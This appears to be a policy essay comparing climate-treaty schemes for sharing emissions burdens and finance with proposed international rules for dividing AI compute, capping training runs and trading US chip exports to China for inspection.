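| Yearly emissions | $E_t$ |
| Emissions per person | $E_t / P_t$ |
| Consumption-based emissions | $E_t - X_t + M_t$ |
| Cumulative emissions | $\sum_t E_t$ |
| Cumulative emissions per person | $\sum_t E_t / P_{\text{today}}$ |

*A Comparative Analysis of Greenhouse Gas Emissions by Developed and Developing Countries* (Beynon, Wickstead and Veale, 2026) compares the last formula, which divides total emissions by today's population, with two alternatives. One adds up the per-person figures of every year, $\sum_t (E_t/P_t)$. The other divides total emissions by the sum of all the yearly populations. In the paper's example, two countries have identical emissions per person for a century, but the population of one grows at 2 per cent a year and that of the other at 1 per cent. Dividing by today's population makes the faster-growing country look nearly a fifth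 cleaner, while dividing by the summed populations makes it look nearly a fifth dirtier. Adding up the yearly per-person figures gives both countries the same result. India's population has grown faster than China's, so the formula in the table favours India.

| | United States | EU | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases in 2025 (billion tonnes) | 6.0 | 3.2 | 16.0 | 4.5 |
| The same, per person (tonnes) | 17.5 | 7.1 | 11.1 | 3.1 |
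| Share of fossil CO₂, 1850–2024 | 24.2% | 16.7% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Share of CO₂ including land use, 1850–2025 | 20% | 12% | 13% | about 3% |
| The same, per person alive today (tonnes) | 1,550 | 710 | 240 | 60 |
| Share of all greenhouse gases including land use, 1990–2024 | 14.4% | 8.9% | 18.8% | 5.7% |

The 2025 figures come from *The 2025 emissions data* (Schulz and Bozesan, 2026), which summarises the European Union's EDGAR database and leaves out land use. The EU total is its per-person figure multiplied by about 450 million people. The shares up to 2024 come from Beynon and colleagues, and those in the last row include land use, mainly forest clearing. The two rows on carbon dioxide including land use are based on *World’s biggest historic polluter* (Evans, 2026), with some arithmetic for the per-person amounts.

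### China's changing position

Low emissions per person used to be one of China's best arguments against Europe, but China now emits 57 per cent more per person than the EU and about two-thirds more than the world average of 6.6 tonnes. India can still make this argument because it emits less than half the world average per person.

China has also caught up with Europe on historical emissions. Carbon Brief's *Which countries are historically responsible for climate change?* attributed 11 per cent of the carbon dioxide emitted from 1850 to 2021 to China. Three years later, Evans and Viisainen (2024) found in *China's emissions have now caused more global warming than EU* that China had overtaken the 27 EU members. On fossil carbon dioxide alone, the EU was still ahead by roughly 16 billion tonnes at the end of 2024. But China emits about 10 billion tonnes more than the EU each year, so it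 has probably passed the EU on that measure during 2026.

Cumulative emissions per person still favour China. The world average is about 320 tonnes for each person alive today, and China's figure is 240. If populations and emissions stayed as they are, China would reach the world average in about 25 years and the EU's figure in about 130. Neither the historical measure nor the per-person one helps China as much on its own, so a Chinese negotiator has good reason to combine them.

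The ranking also depends on the start date. The United States leads by a wide margin if the count of emissions begins in 1850, but China leads if it begins in 1990, the year of the IPCC's first report. Some people defend the later date by arguing that governments couldn't be blamed for damage they didn't know about. Beynon and colleagues prefer 1850 for measuring responsibility because more than half of all emissions came before 1990.

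Counting emissions by consumption lowers China's total only modestly. Rhodium Group, a research firm, put China's 2019 greenhouse gas emissions at roughly 13 billion tonnes by consumption and about 14 billion within its borders. Beynon and colleagues cite a calculation in which counting by consumption lowers China's share of cumulative carbon dioxide emissions by 1.1 percentage points and raises the American share by 0.3. That is probably enough to put the EU narrowly back ahead of China. However, good trade data go back only to about 1990. Exports accounted for 19 per cent of Great Britain's energy use in 1890, a level similar to China's today, so a longer series would also assign some of Britain's early emissions to the countries that bought its goods.

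Beynon and colleagues reject cumulative emissions per person as a measure of what countries owe. Suppose two countries have the same figure, but one has a million people and the other a billion. If both owe the same amount of money, each person in the small country pays a thousand times more. This objection is valid against using the measure to set national bills, but not against the Chinese proposals, which give every person the same allowance and multiply it by population.

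### Schemes for dividing the effort

In May 1997, a few months before the Kyoto conference, Brazil proposed that industrialised countries share their cuts in proportion to the warming each had caused. If $\Delta T_i$ is the temperature rise due to country $i$, its share of the group's total effort would be

$$\frac{\Delta T_i}{\sum_j \Delta T_j}$$

Countries that industrialised early, such as Britain, would have had to cut emissions by a larger percentage than latecomers such as Japan. Countries that missed their targets would have paid into a fund for clean projects in developing countries.

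The proposal set no targets for China, but a formula based on warming can apply to any country. Beynon and colleagues now attribute 13 per cent of the warming since 1850 to China and 10.5 per cent to the EU. Developing countries together account for 54 per cent, if the count includes land use and all the main greenhouse gases except fluorinated gases.

Contraction and convergence is a scheme that Aubrey Meyer and the Global Commons Institute, a small London group, promoted in the 1990s. The world first agrees on a shrinking total (the contraction). Each country's share of it then moves from its present share of emissions to its share of population by an agreed year (the convergence). In the simplest version, country $i$ receives the share

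$$s_i(t) = (1-w_t)\,s_i(0) + w_t\,p_i$$

where $s_i(0)$ is its starting share of emissions, $p_i$ its share of world population, and $w_t$ a weight that rises from 0 to 1.

In 1997 China produced about a seventh of the world's fossil carbon dioxide and had about a fifth of its people, so convergence to equal per-capita emissions would have raised its share of emissions. Today convergence would lower it. According to Argus Media's *Global GHG emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (2026), China produces 29.5 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and has just under 18 per cent of its population. Convergence would cut China's share by two-fifths and more than double India's, from 8.3 per cent to about 18 per cent.

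Chinese scholars raised another objection to convergence, that it ignores emissions before the start date and lets rich countries keep larger allowances until the convergence year. Around 2009, two groups in Beijing published alternatives based on cumulative emissions per person. Pan Jiahua, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and his colleagues divided a 1900–2050 carbon budget equally among the world's people, or about 2.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person per year. Ding Zhongli, a geologist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, used the same period and a limit of 470 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air. He found that most developed countries had already used their allowance to 2050. In a 2010 television interview, Ding defended equal shares by asking whether Chinese people counted as people.

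Both schemes subtract what a country has already emitted from its equal share of the whole budget $B$:

$$A_i = B\,\frac{P_i}{P_{\text{world}}} - \sum_t E_{i,t}$$

CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by Australia's national science agency, puts the remaining budget for 2°C at 1,035 billion tonnes. Adding human emissions since 1850 brings the total to about 3,700 billion tonnes, or 450 tonnes for each person alive today.

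| Billion tonnes of CO₂ | United States | EU | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share of the whole budget | 155 | 205 | 635 | 660 |
| Emitted since 1850 | 542 | 318 | 336 | about 90 |
| Left | −385 | −115 | 300 | 570 |

China would have nearly 25 years left at its current rate of emissions, and India more than 180. The United States would begin with a debt of more than 75 years' emissions. Under the smaller budget for 1.5°C, China would have about 12 years left. Hickel reached a similar result in 2020 using a stricter limit that the world passed in 1990. According to Beynon and colleagues, he held the UNFCCC's Annex I countries responsible for 90 per cent of emissions above that limit, and noted that China would soon exceed its fair share.

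### Why no treaty adopted a formula

No climate treaty uses any of these schemes. The preamble of the UNFCCC mentions the historical emissions of developed countries and the low emissions per person of developing ones, but it attaches no number to either. At Kyoto, governments bargained over percentages and referred Brazil's formula to a technical body for study. Only the fund survived, in altered form, as a way to pay for emission cuts in developing countries. Under the Paris Agreement, each state makes its own case for why its pledge is fair. The Montreal Protocol came closest to a per-person rule, with a ceiling on consumption per person for countries using the grace period.

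With a formula, every government knows its obligations before it signs, and under consensus rules any government that stands to lose heavily can block the agreement. No American president could have submitted a treaty to the Senate that began by assigning the United States an emissions debt of several hundred billion tonnes. Governments could also argue over the formula's inputs indefinitely. Beynon and colleagues assign developed countries between 34 and 62 per cent of historical responsibility, depending on which countries and gases they include.

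China has often cited historical emissions and emissions per person, but it joined the UNFCCC, Kyoto and Paris without a formula based on either. It was probably wary of a budget formula because that would have given it a limit in tonnes, which it has avoided since Copenhagen, and the limit would have become tighter as its emissions grew. Citing the historical record helped China reject other countries' demands without committing it to a number.

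### Equal shares of compute

The same arithmetic gives more extreme results for AI compute. Epoch AI's often-quoted figures for clusters of AI chips, calculated in May 2025, put the United States' share at 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent. On these figures, the United States has five times China's compute, or about 21 times as much per person, given populations of 340 million and 1.41 billion. If the two countries divided a joint compute budget equally per person, China would get 81 per cent of it, compared with the 17 per cent or so of their combined compute that it has now.

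The gap is wider in newer data. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) estimates from customs data that 72 per cent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China makes itself. On these figures, the United States has about seven times as much compute as China in total and 30 times as much per person. China's current share of the two countries' combined compute falls to 12 per cent, but its equal share remains 81 per cent because it depends only on population.

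| | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world compute delivered since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | part of the remaining 18% |
| Equal shares, budget for two countries | 19% | 81% | |
| Equal shares, budget for three countries | 11% | 44% | 45% |
| Equal shares, budget for the whole world | 4% | 17% | 18% |

India has slightly more people than China and far less compute, so a per-person rule favours India most. China would gain much less from such a rule in a global treaty than in a bilateral one. Its share would rise from 10 to 17 per cent, while the American share would have to fall by 94 per cent. Even that gain may not last, because Europe 2031 assumes that China will hold about 15 per cent of world compute, measured in electrical power, by 2031 anyway. An equal-shares rule could then mainly help India, as it now does on emissions.

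Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, or about 2 for every thousand people. Applying the customs-based shares to this total gives the United States 36 per thousand people and China 1.2. An equal per-capita share for India would be about 3 million H100-equivalents, which would cost around $95 billion at the 2025 price of an H100 server. India could not use its full allowance soon. If the treaty allowed trading, India would probably lease most of it to American companies, which would keep their data centres running and pay India for permission. This might be fair, but it would not slow AI development.

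Negotiators would also have to decide whether to assign compute to countries by the location, owner or user of the chips, a choice similar to the dispute over consumption-based emissions. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use. Counting by consumption lowers China's carbon total because China makes goods for foreigners, but it would lower the American compute total because data centres in the United States serve users all over the world. Chinese training runs on rented foreign chips would count towards China's total.

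### A cumulative measure for training compute

The historical version of this argument would add up the FLOP each country has ever used for training. A chart by the writer Poleg comes close to this. It uses Epoch AI's database of notable models to break down training compute year by year, and shows that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. But the database doesn't cover every model, and nobody outside the companies knows how much compute their unpublished experiments used.

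A rough estimate is possible from the gap between the two countries. If training compute grows by a factor of $a$ each year, and China follows the same path $L$ years behind, the ratio of their cumulative totals is

$$\frac{F_{US}}{F_{China}} = a^L$$

Assuming fourfold growth and the six-month lag that Scher and colleagues estimate, the American total is only twice China's. The customs-based figures suggest a ratio closer to seven. Per person, the cumulative American total is therefore between 8 and 30 times China's, if one of these methods is roughly right.

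Such a record would consist mostly of recent use. If training compute grows fourfold a year, 75 per cent of all the training compute ever used falls within the latest year, and 94 per cent within the latest two. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, 60 per cent of all the computing power ever sold is less than a year old. By contrast, emissions in 2025 were under 2 per cent of the total since 1850.

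A latecomer could therefore quickly lose a historical claim to compute. If a country that had never trained a model matched American training for one year, it would have 75 per cent of the American cumulative total. China passed the United States in yearly carbon dioxide emissions around 2006, but twenty years later its cumulative total is only 62 per cent of the American one. This slow change has kept the historical argument useful to China for decades.

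### Whether past training runs create a debt

The argument from past emissions is that a country that emitted more than its share has harmed others and taken part of their share, whether or not it knew at the time. Carbon dioxide emitted in 1950 is still warming the planet, and every tonne emitted then has reduced what others can emit within a given temperature limit.

A finished training run leaves no comparable residue. Climate accounts already include the emissions from generating the electricity it used. The trained model can do harm if someone misuses it, but the harm depends on what the model does and who controls it. Two models trained with the same number of FLOP can differ greatly on both counts, so the total FLOP used would be a poor measure of damage.

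It is also hard to identify a shared limit that past training runs have used up. If the danger begins when a single run exceeds some level, smaller runs in the past don't change that level, however many there were. Chips are scarce at any given time, so one that an American company buys this year is unavailable to an Indian company. But factories make more chips each year, whereas nobody can quickly add to the carbon budget.

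A better argument for a debt is that American companies may have reduced the compute needed to build something dangerous, because they learned from each large training run how to get more from the next. If so, they have used up part of a safety margin that belonged to everyone. But the same knowledge helped their competitors, who learned from published research and from released models without paying for the early experiments. China's developers gained a great deal this way.

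Even if the leading AI countries owe other countries compensation, a larger training allowance is a bad way to provide it. Under a carbon budget, India can emit more and the United States less without changing the total. A cap on single training runs has no total to divide, so a higher limit for China would add to the danger however strictly the treaty limited the United States. Money, access or safety research would be better forms of compensation.

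China's grievance over American export controls is about exclusion and doesn't depend on past use. It has no counterpart in the climate record, because no one stopped China from burning coal in the nineteenth century. Equal shares per person are not an obvious remedy for exclusion, since they would give India at least as much as China.

### Compute as a development claim

The case for equal access to compute is stronger when based on future need. Compute may become an input to most kinds of work, as electricity did. Countries with little of it would then depend on foreign companies for medical advice, teaching and government services, often through systems built for other languages. Those companies could raise prices, and their governments could cut off access during a dispute. The dependent countries would also miss out on the skilled jobs and tax revenue that come with building AI. On this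 view, a compute cap based on present holdings would preserve the advantage of countries that already have the most compute, as developing countries feared early climate limits would do for those that industrialised first.

One reply is that countries can share the benefits of AI without sharing frontier training. A household in Bihar can't use electricity that a family in Ohio has already used, but a model trained once can run in both places. A hospital needs a reliable model and enough chips to run it, and gains nothing from a national right to train systems above $10^{26}$ FLOP. If very large training runs are dangerous, twenty countries would be better off with good access to existing models than with the right to train such systems.

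This reply is convincing about training, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about dependence. Access that a foreign government can withdraw is worth less than a data centre at home. A fair treaty would have to apply the same limit on training runs everywhere, while letting countries keep copies of useful models and own enough chips to run them. It could perhaps do this by guaranteeing a minimum number of chips per person.

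Such a minimum would still need inspection, because the chips that run models can also train them. An equal share of today's stock would give India 3 million H100-equivalents. Working together, they could reach $10^{24}$ FLOP, the limit in the strictest drafts, in under six minutes.

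## Duties conditional on money and technology: from Article 4.7 to AI chips

Developing countries have long argued that richer ones should pay for part of their commitments under the climate treaties. Article 4.7 of the UNFCCC comes close to making this a condition, stating that how far developing countries carry out their commitments "will depend on" how far developed countries deliver the finance and technology they promised. In an AI treaty, the technology would be advanced chips, which the United States restricts and China has been reluctant to import.

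### How binding the condition is

The text of Article 4.7 gives little support to its strictest reading, that a developing country may stop carrying out its duties if the money doesn't arrive. It doesn't specify a sum or who decides whether developed countries have fallen short, and the duties in Article 4.1 bind all parties without mentioning payment. On the weakest reading, the article is only an observation that governments can't carry out duties they can't afford.

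In its written statement to the ICJ, *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2024), China argued that the ambition of developing countries' emission cuts depends on the support they receive. It applied Article 4.7 to their reporting duties too, and said that any judgment of whether a developing country has met its adaptation duties should also consider the support it was given. On this view, a lack of money would be a partial excuse, weighed case by case.

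The later texts that China cited are weaker than Article 4.7. The Cancún decisions of 2010 recognise that developing countries "could enhance" their efforts depending on support, and Article 4.5 of the Paris Agreement says that more support "will allow for higher ambition". In both, only the extra effort depends on support, and the basic duty applies without it. The developed countries' duty to provide finance is firmer. The ICJ read the finance duty in the Paris Agreement as a restatement of the one in Article 4.3 of the UNFCCC, as Völkerrechtsblog's *Who Pays* explains, so failing to pay at all would breach the law.

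China has mostly used Article 4.7 as a bargaining argument for developing countries in general. In its January 2010 letter notifying the UN of its Copenhagen target, China cited Article 4.7 and described the measures as voluntary, but it didn't make the target conditional on any payment. In its 2021 pledge, China said it acts on climate "not at others' request but on China's own initiative", as the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies records. India, by contrast, tied its 2015 target for clean power to technology transfer and cheap finance.

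### The Multilateral Fund

The Montreal Protocol's 1990 amendment contains an older and much stronger version of the condition. It also makes developing countries' compliance depend on finance and technology transfer, but it adds a procedure. A developing country that has taken all practicable steps and still can't comply, because the promised help fell short, may notify the protocol's secretariat. The parties must consider the case at their next meeting, and until then nobody may start non-compliance proceedings against the country.

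The same amendment created the Multilateral Fund. Industrialised states pay into it roughly in proportion to their national income and renew its funding every three years. The first budget was $160 million. Up to $80 million more, meant mainly for China and India, would be added if more developing countries joined.

The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", the extra costs a country bears because of the protocol. Suppose a refrigerator factory needs a new production line that would cost $2 million with CFCs and $3 million without them. The incremental cost is $1 million, minus anything the factory saves by running the CFC-free line. Payments for patents and royalties can also count. The cost is "agreed" because the applicant and the fund negotiate it.

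A UN agency or the World Bank prepares each project with the country concerned, and the fund's secretariat checks the costs. An Executive Committee of seven members from developing countries and seven from industrialised ones then decides. If the members can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group, so neither donors nor recipients can impose one.

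The rules favour countries that used to make the harmful chemicals. In 2026 Nigeria wanted to study whether it could produce hydrocarbon refrigerants, which do far less damage to the climate than HFCs. The secretariat replied that only the fund's budget for producers could cover this, and Nigeria had never made HFCs or HCFCs. Nigeria dropped the study from its plan, and EIA complains that this leaves countries like Nigeria dependent on imports.

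China has received well over $1 billion from the fund, more than any other country. The committee agreed in 1999 to pay $150 million for closing China's CFC factories, and in 2013 to pay up to $385 million for ending its HCFC production. China received the money in instalments, and auditors checked the factories along the way. The committee refused to pay for converting any plant built after 25 July 1995, which removed the incentive to build a CFC factory in order to be paid for closing it.

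### Credits from Chinese projects

The Kyoto Protocol channelled money to China through the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM). Industrialised states could meet part of their emissions targets by buying credits from projects in developing countries, each representing one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent avoided. China had no target of its own, so it could sell credits without having to make further cuts to replace them. Its projects earned roughly 60 per cent of all credits issued by the end of 2012.

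The most lucrative projects destroyed HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. The CDM counted a tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A factory that produced 30 kilograms of HFC-23 for each tonne of refrigerant earned about 350 credits by destroying the gas, or €3,500 at €10 each. Michael Wara, an American lawyer, calculated in 2007 that producers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant. He estimated that the credits would cost buyers €4.7 billion by 2012, while destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million.

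Eleven of the 19 HFC-23 projects were in China, and the Chinese government took 65 per cent of their credit revenue for a climate fund. The CDM excluded new factories, but existing ones had a reason to keep making HCFC-22 and little reason to reduce the HFC-23 waste. The European Union stopped accepting the credits in 2013. Air measurements later showed that global HFC-23 emissions reached a record in 2018, although China and India had reported destroying most of theirs.

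The CDM transferred some technology, mainly as imported equipment with training to run it. Chemical companies bought foreign incinerators, and early wind farms used European turbines. Surveys of project documents found that a little over a third of projects claimed to transfer technology, though developers had an incentive to claim this.

### Why the patent demands failed, and why it mattered little

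Before Copenhagen, China and the Group of 77 asked for much more, including compulsory licences for climate technology and public money to buy out patents. The United States and other industrialised countries refused. The Cancún decisions left out patents and instead created a technology committee and an advice centre. Companies owned most of the patents, so a government that promised to transfer them would have had to buy them or override its own patent law.

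China got the technology anyway. The basic designs of wind turbines and silicon solar cells were old, and several foreign firms competed to sell licences and production equipment. Chinese turbine makers bought designs from smaller European companies, and solar firms bought whole production lines. China then became the main exporter of solar equipment, and in July 2025 it began restricting its own exports of some battery-making technology.

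China has done something similar with AI. In April 2026 its planning agency blocked the American company Meta from buying Manus, which makes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user). Manus had moved to Singapore, but Zhang (2026) reports that officials classed some of its functions as key technology that needs approval before leaving China.

Advanced chips are harder to obtain this way than solar panels were. Zhang notes that China still depends on foreign lithography machines, which print the circuits, and that its chipmakers remain behind those of Taiwan and South Korea.

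### American rules and Chinese limits in late 2026

The United States has changed its rules on chip sales to China several times since April 2025. It first required licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. Nvidia took a charge of $5.5 billion, according to dpa-AFX's *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200.

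Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) sets out the terms that followed in January. The US Commerce Department reviews applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case. Shipments to China may not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use. Each chip must also pass tests in the United States, where it incurs a 25 per cent tariff. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain off limits.

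| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Trump allows H200 sales | Officials consider tying imports to purchases of Chinese chips |
| February 2026 | First licence, for a small quantity | No import approval yet |
| March 2026 | Nvidia reports clearance from both governments | Customers place orders |
| May 2026 | Ten Chinese buyers have licences | Buyers hold back on government guidance |
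| July 2026 | | Officials say firms may buy limited quantities for training |
| November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipments; new rule on rented compute | Large-scale imports still unapproved |

Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* gives a purchase limit of 75,000 chips. The limit is presumably per company, because far more than 75,000 chips later reached Hong Kong. In November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting there for permission to enter mainland China, according to two people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

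The stockpile of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which show $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter to 25 October. An eight-chip H200 server cost around $300,000 in China a year earlier, or $37,500 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy only about 64,000 chips. Unless the 600,000 figure is wrong, most of the chips must have been sold in other quarters or not yet sold. If it is right, the stockpile is more than half as large as China's whole stock, which Koopmanschap and Barten put at 1.12 million chips.

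Nvidia has given no reason for stopping its chip sales to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* points out that the H200 was by then two generations behind Nvidia's best chips. Beijing has held back because it doesn't want Chinese companies to depend on American suppliers, and it reportedly worries that chips routed through the United States could carry hidden vulnerabilities. Chinese companies still want the chips. By the end of October, the price of an H200 server had tripled in a year to about $900,000.

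The United States has also begun restricting rented compute. Since 19 November 2026, anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if it will give Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s or H200s. At half their peak speed, that many chips could complete a training run of $10^{24}$ FLOP in 16 days, so the rule would still allow runs as large as the strictest published drafts permit. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list.

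### What an exchange would involve

Under one possible conditional deal, the United States would license a certain number of advanced chips each year, and China in return would keep its training runs below an agreed ceiling and let inspectors into its large data centres. The January 2026 terms impose a tariff and checks on buyers, but they do not limit what Chinese developers may train or require China to admit inspectors.

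Some supporters of the export controls expected them to lead to a bargain. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* quotes one who hoped to leave adversaries "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". The essay argues that the controls have made an international agreement on AI safety impossible, because such an agreement would need China's participation. The controls have damaged trust, but Washington could also relax them in return for a cap.

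It could pay in several forms, which differ in how much it could later take back.

| Payment | If Washington stops | What China keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | No new deliveries | The chips already delivered, for several years |
| Chipmaking machines | Spare parts and servicing end | The machines, for as long as it can maintain them, and the experience |
| Rented compute abroad | Access can end at once | Only the models already trained |

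Neither side would want to deliver everything first. The Multilateral Fund's instalments offer a model, with each shipment following an inspection. But instalments lose their hold towards the end. If there are $N$ shipments worth $v$ each to China, and breaking the cap would gain it $g$, then after $k$ shipments China has a reason to comply only while

$$(N-k)\,v > g$$

Suppose China will get six shipments of 100,000 chips each if it keeps to the cap, and breaking the cap is worth as much to Beijing as 150,000 chips. China does better by complying after the fourth shipment, when 200,000 chips are still to come, but not after the fifth, when only 100,000 are left. An open-ended supply would avoid this problem, and because new chips soon outclass old ones, China would keep needing deliveries.

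A completed training run can't be taken back either. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so 600,000 of them, if one run could use them all at half speed, would reach $10^{27}$ FLOP in under three weeks. Yearly inspections would come far too late. The treaty could require the chips to be delivered straight to data centres where inspectors were already working, which would make the imported chips easier to watch than those China made itself or smuggled in.

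The United States could also cheat, by delaying licences, adding conditions or letting its own developers exceed the cap. China could retaliate, for instance by reinstating its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which was suspended until late November 2026, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Poor countries that did not receive the climate finance they expected had less leverage, since they could do little except cut emissions less.

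### The objection from Washington

The Multilateral Fund paid for substitutes for CFCs, whereas this deal would compensate China with AI chips, which the treaty is meant to control. Each chip delivered would also shorten the time China needed to exceed the cap.

This objection is weaker than it sounds for a cap on single training runs, because China's existing stock of chips already calls for constant inspection. If each of its 1.12 million chips matched an H100 and all of them could work on one run, they would reach $10^{27}$ FLOP in about ten days. Another 600,000 would cut that to seven. Any real run would take far longer in either case. Under a cap on national stocks, deliveries could count towards China's allowance and so wouldn't raise the limit, but Washington would still be helping a rival to reach it sooner. More chips would also let Chinese companies and armed forces run more copies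 of their models, which many in Congress would oppose whatever the treaty said about training.

Washington might prefer to offer chips suited to running models and less useful for training them. But in July Beijing reportedly wanted to import H200s for training and have companies run their models on Chinese processors. The chips that would worry Washington least would therefore compete most directly with those of Chinese chipmakers. There is still some demand, with ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent having ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia chip that complies with the export rules, at a total list price of over $35 billion.

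### The objection from Beijing

A supply that another government can cut off is poor compensation for a permanent limit. Countries that receive money from the Multilateral Fund hold half the seats on the committee that spends it, whereas a single American department grants the chip licences and can change their terms. Rented compute would be the least reliable compensation, because under the November rule chips already installed in a foreign data centre may need a new authorisation if their use changes (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

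Early delivery would reassure Beijing, but it would use up Washington's leverage. The stockpile of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong shows how little leverage remains after export. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so the chips mainly lack Beijing's permission to move. Washington could hardly offer them again in exchange for a cap.

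An AI treaty should also avoid attaching a clause like Article 4.7 to its limit on single training runs. If China's compliance depended on deliveries, a late shipment would give it grounds to exceed the limit. Even the Montreal procedure protects a country until the next meeting of the parties, which could be months away, and a training run takes weeks. China could instead have the right to suspend a less urgent duty, such as a limit on its total stock of chips, while the limit on single runs stayed in force.

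### How Chinese chipmaking weakens the offer

In the formula above, $v$ is the advantage of an imported chip over what China could make or buy elsewhere. It falls as Chinese chips improve, and the controls encourage that improvement. Zhang reports that they have raised Chinese companies' costs but sped up the search for domestic alternatives. Zhang adds that DeepSeek's V4 model, released in April 2026, reportedly works closely with chips from Huawei and Cambricon. American officials seem to have drawn a similar conclusion, since they reopened H200 sales partly to slow China's push for independence, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

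The price of H200 servers has tripled, which suggests that Chinese chips are not yet good or plentiful enough to replace them. Beijing would probably value lithography machines more than finished chips, but the machines would help China make chips that no exporter had counted, and Washington would have less to offer in the next round. Washington's offer of finished chips is likely to be worth more now than in a few years, though it would probably have to include something newer than the H200 to tempt Beijing.

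## Whether China must pay: climate finance from Paris to Baku and Antalya

In 1992 a fixed set of rich states, which did not include China, accepted a legal duty to pay for climate action in poorer countries. China gives money anyway, and developed countries have tried for years to make its contributions obligatory.

### Who owes climate finance

| Provision | Who it covers | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
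| UNFCCC, Article 4.3 | Annex II states | They "shall provide" new and additional money |
| Paris Agreement, Article 9.1 | "Developed country Parties" | They "shall provide" finance, continuing their existing obligations |
| Paris Agreement, Article 9.2 | "Other Parties" | They "are encouraged" to give voluntarily |
| Paris Agreement, Article 9.7 | Both groups | Developed states must report what they give; others may |

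Annex II is part of the UNFCCC, although Dialogue Earth's *As new sources of climate finance grow, the poorest are neglected* places it under the Paris Agreement. The Paris Agreement has no such list. Its Article 9.1 asks developed countries to pay "in continuation of their existing obligations" under the UNFCCC, so a state that had no obligation to pay under that treaty has none to continue. China is in this position, as are South Korea, Israel and Singapore.

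Article 9.2 lets these states give without admitting a debt. The wording suited China, which had promised 20 billion yuan for a South-South climate fund two months before the Paris conference. (South-South cooperation means aid and investment between developing countries.)

### The bargain at Baku

Developed countries promised in 2009 to raise $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, and they met that goal two years late, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. In November 2024, governments met in Baku for COP29, that year's UN climate conference, to set the next goal. The European Union, the United States, Australia and others argued that a larger target needed more contributors. Switzerland proposed adding any of the ten largest emitters whose income per head, adjusted for prices, was above about $22,000. China met those criteria but refused any obligation to pay.

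Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang did give the conference a figure, saying that China had "provided and mobilised" more than 177 billion yuan, or about $25 billion, for other developing countries' climate projects since 2016. Developed countries use the same two verbs when they report on their own goal. Dialogue Earth (2025) calls the speech a landmark because Ding presented China's overseas finance as climate finance. Three years earlier, a Chinese white paper had put spending on South-South climate cooperation since 2011 at about 1.2 billion yuan. Most of the difference must come from counting more kinds of finance. Xinhua's report of the speech, published in China Daily as *Chinese vice-premier stresses common but differentiated responsibilities in strengthening global climate governance* (2024), leaves out the sum and concentrates on what developed countries owe.

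The conference settled on at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead". It encouraged developing countries to contribute voluntarily, including through South-South cooperation, and added that these provisions did not affect any country's status as a developing country or a recipient. China could therefore contribute any amount without coming closer to being listed as a donor.

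The rules on what counts also helped China. The money can be public or private, and governments may count all climate lending by multilateral development banks, such as the World Bank. Accounts of the old goal usually included only the share of that lending attributable to developed countries. Loans backed by Chinese capital can now count toward the goal even if China pledges nothing.

*Beyond the Usual Suspects*, a June 2026 working paper from the World Resources Institute, finds that 14 large economies outside Annex II, including China, sent 78 per cent of their 2023 climate finance through multilateral channels. Dialogue Earth puts the multilateral portion at $13.4 billion, about 4.5 per cent of the Baku goal. Some of the increase from $100 billion to $300 billion is therefore money that was already flowing. This supports the complaint in Eco-Business' *Will China lead on global climate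 finance within a shifting world order?* that the new figure reflects little beyond business as usual.

### How much China gives

In 2024 the World Resources Institute estimated China's climate finance at just under $45 billion for 2013 to 2022, or about $4.5 billion a year. That was 6.1 per cent of what developed countries provided. The institute's 2026 paper gives almost the same total, $44.8 billion, for a period one year longer. The two estimates probably use different data, so they don't show that China stopped providing finance. Ding's figure averages just under $3 billion a year, and without a breakdown nobody can tell what he left out.

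The institute used the method of the OECD, which counts loans at face value whatever their terms. The alternative is to count only the gift inside a loan. If a lender hands over $L$ and receives repayments $R_t$ in later years, the grant equivalent at a discount rate $d$ is

$$G = L - \sum_t \frac{R_t}{(1+d)^t}$$

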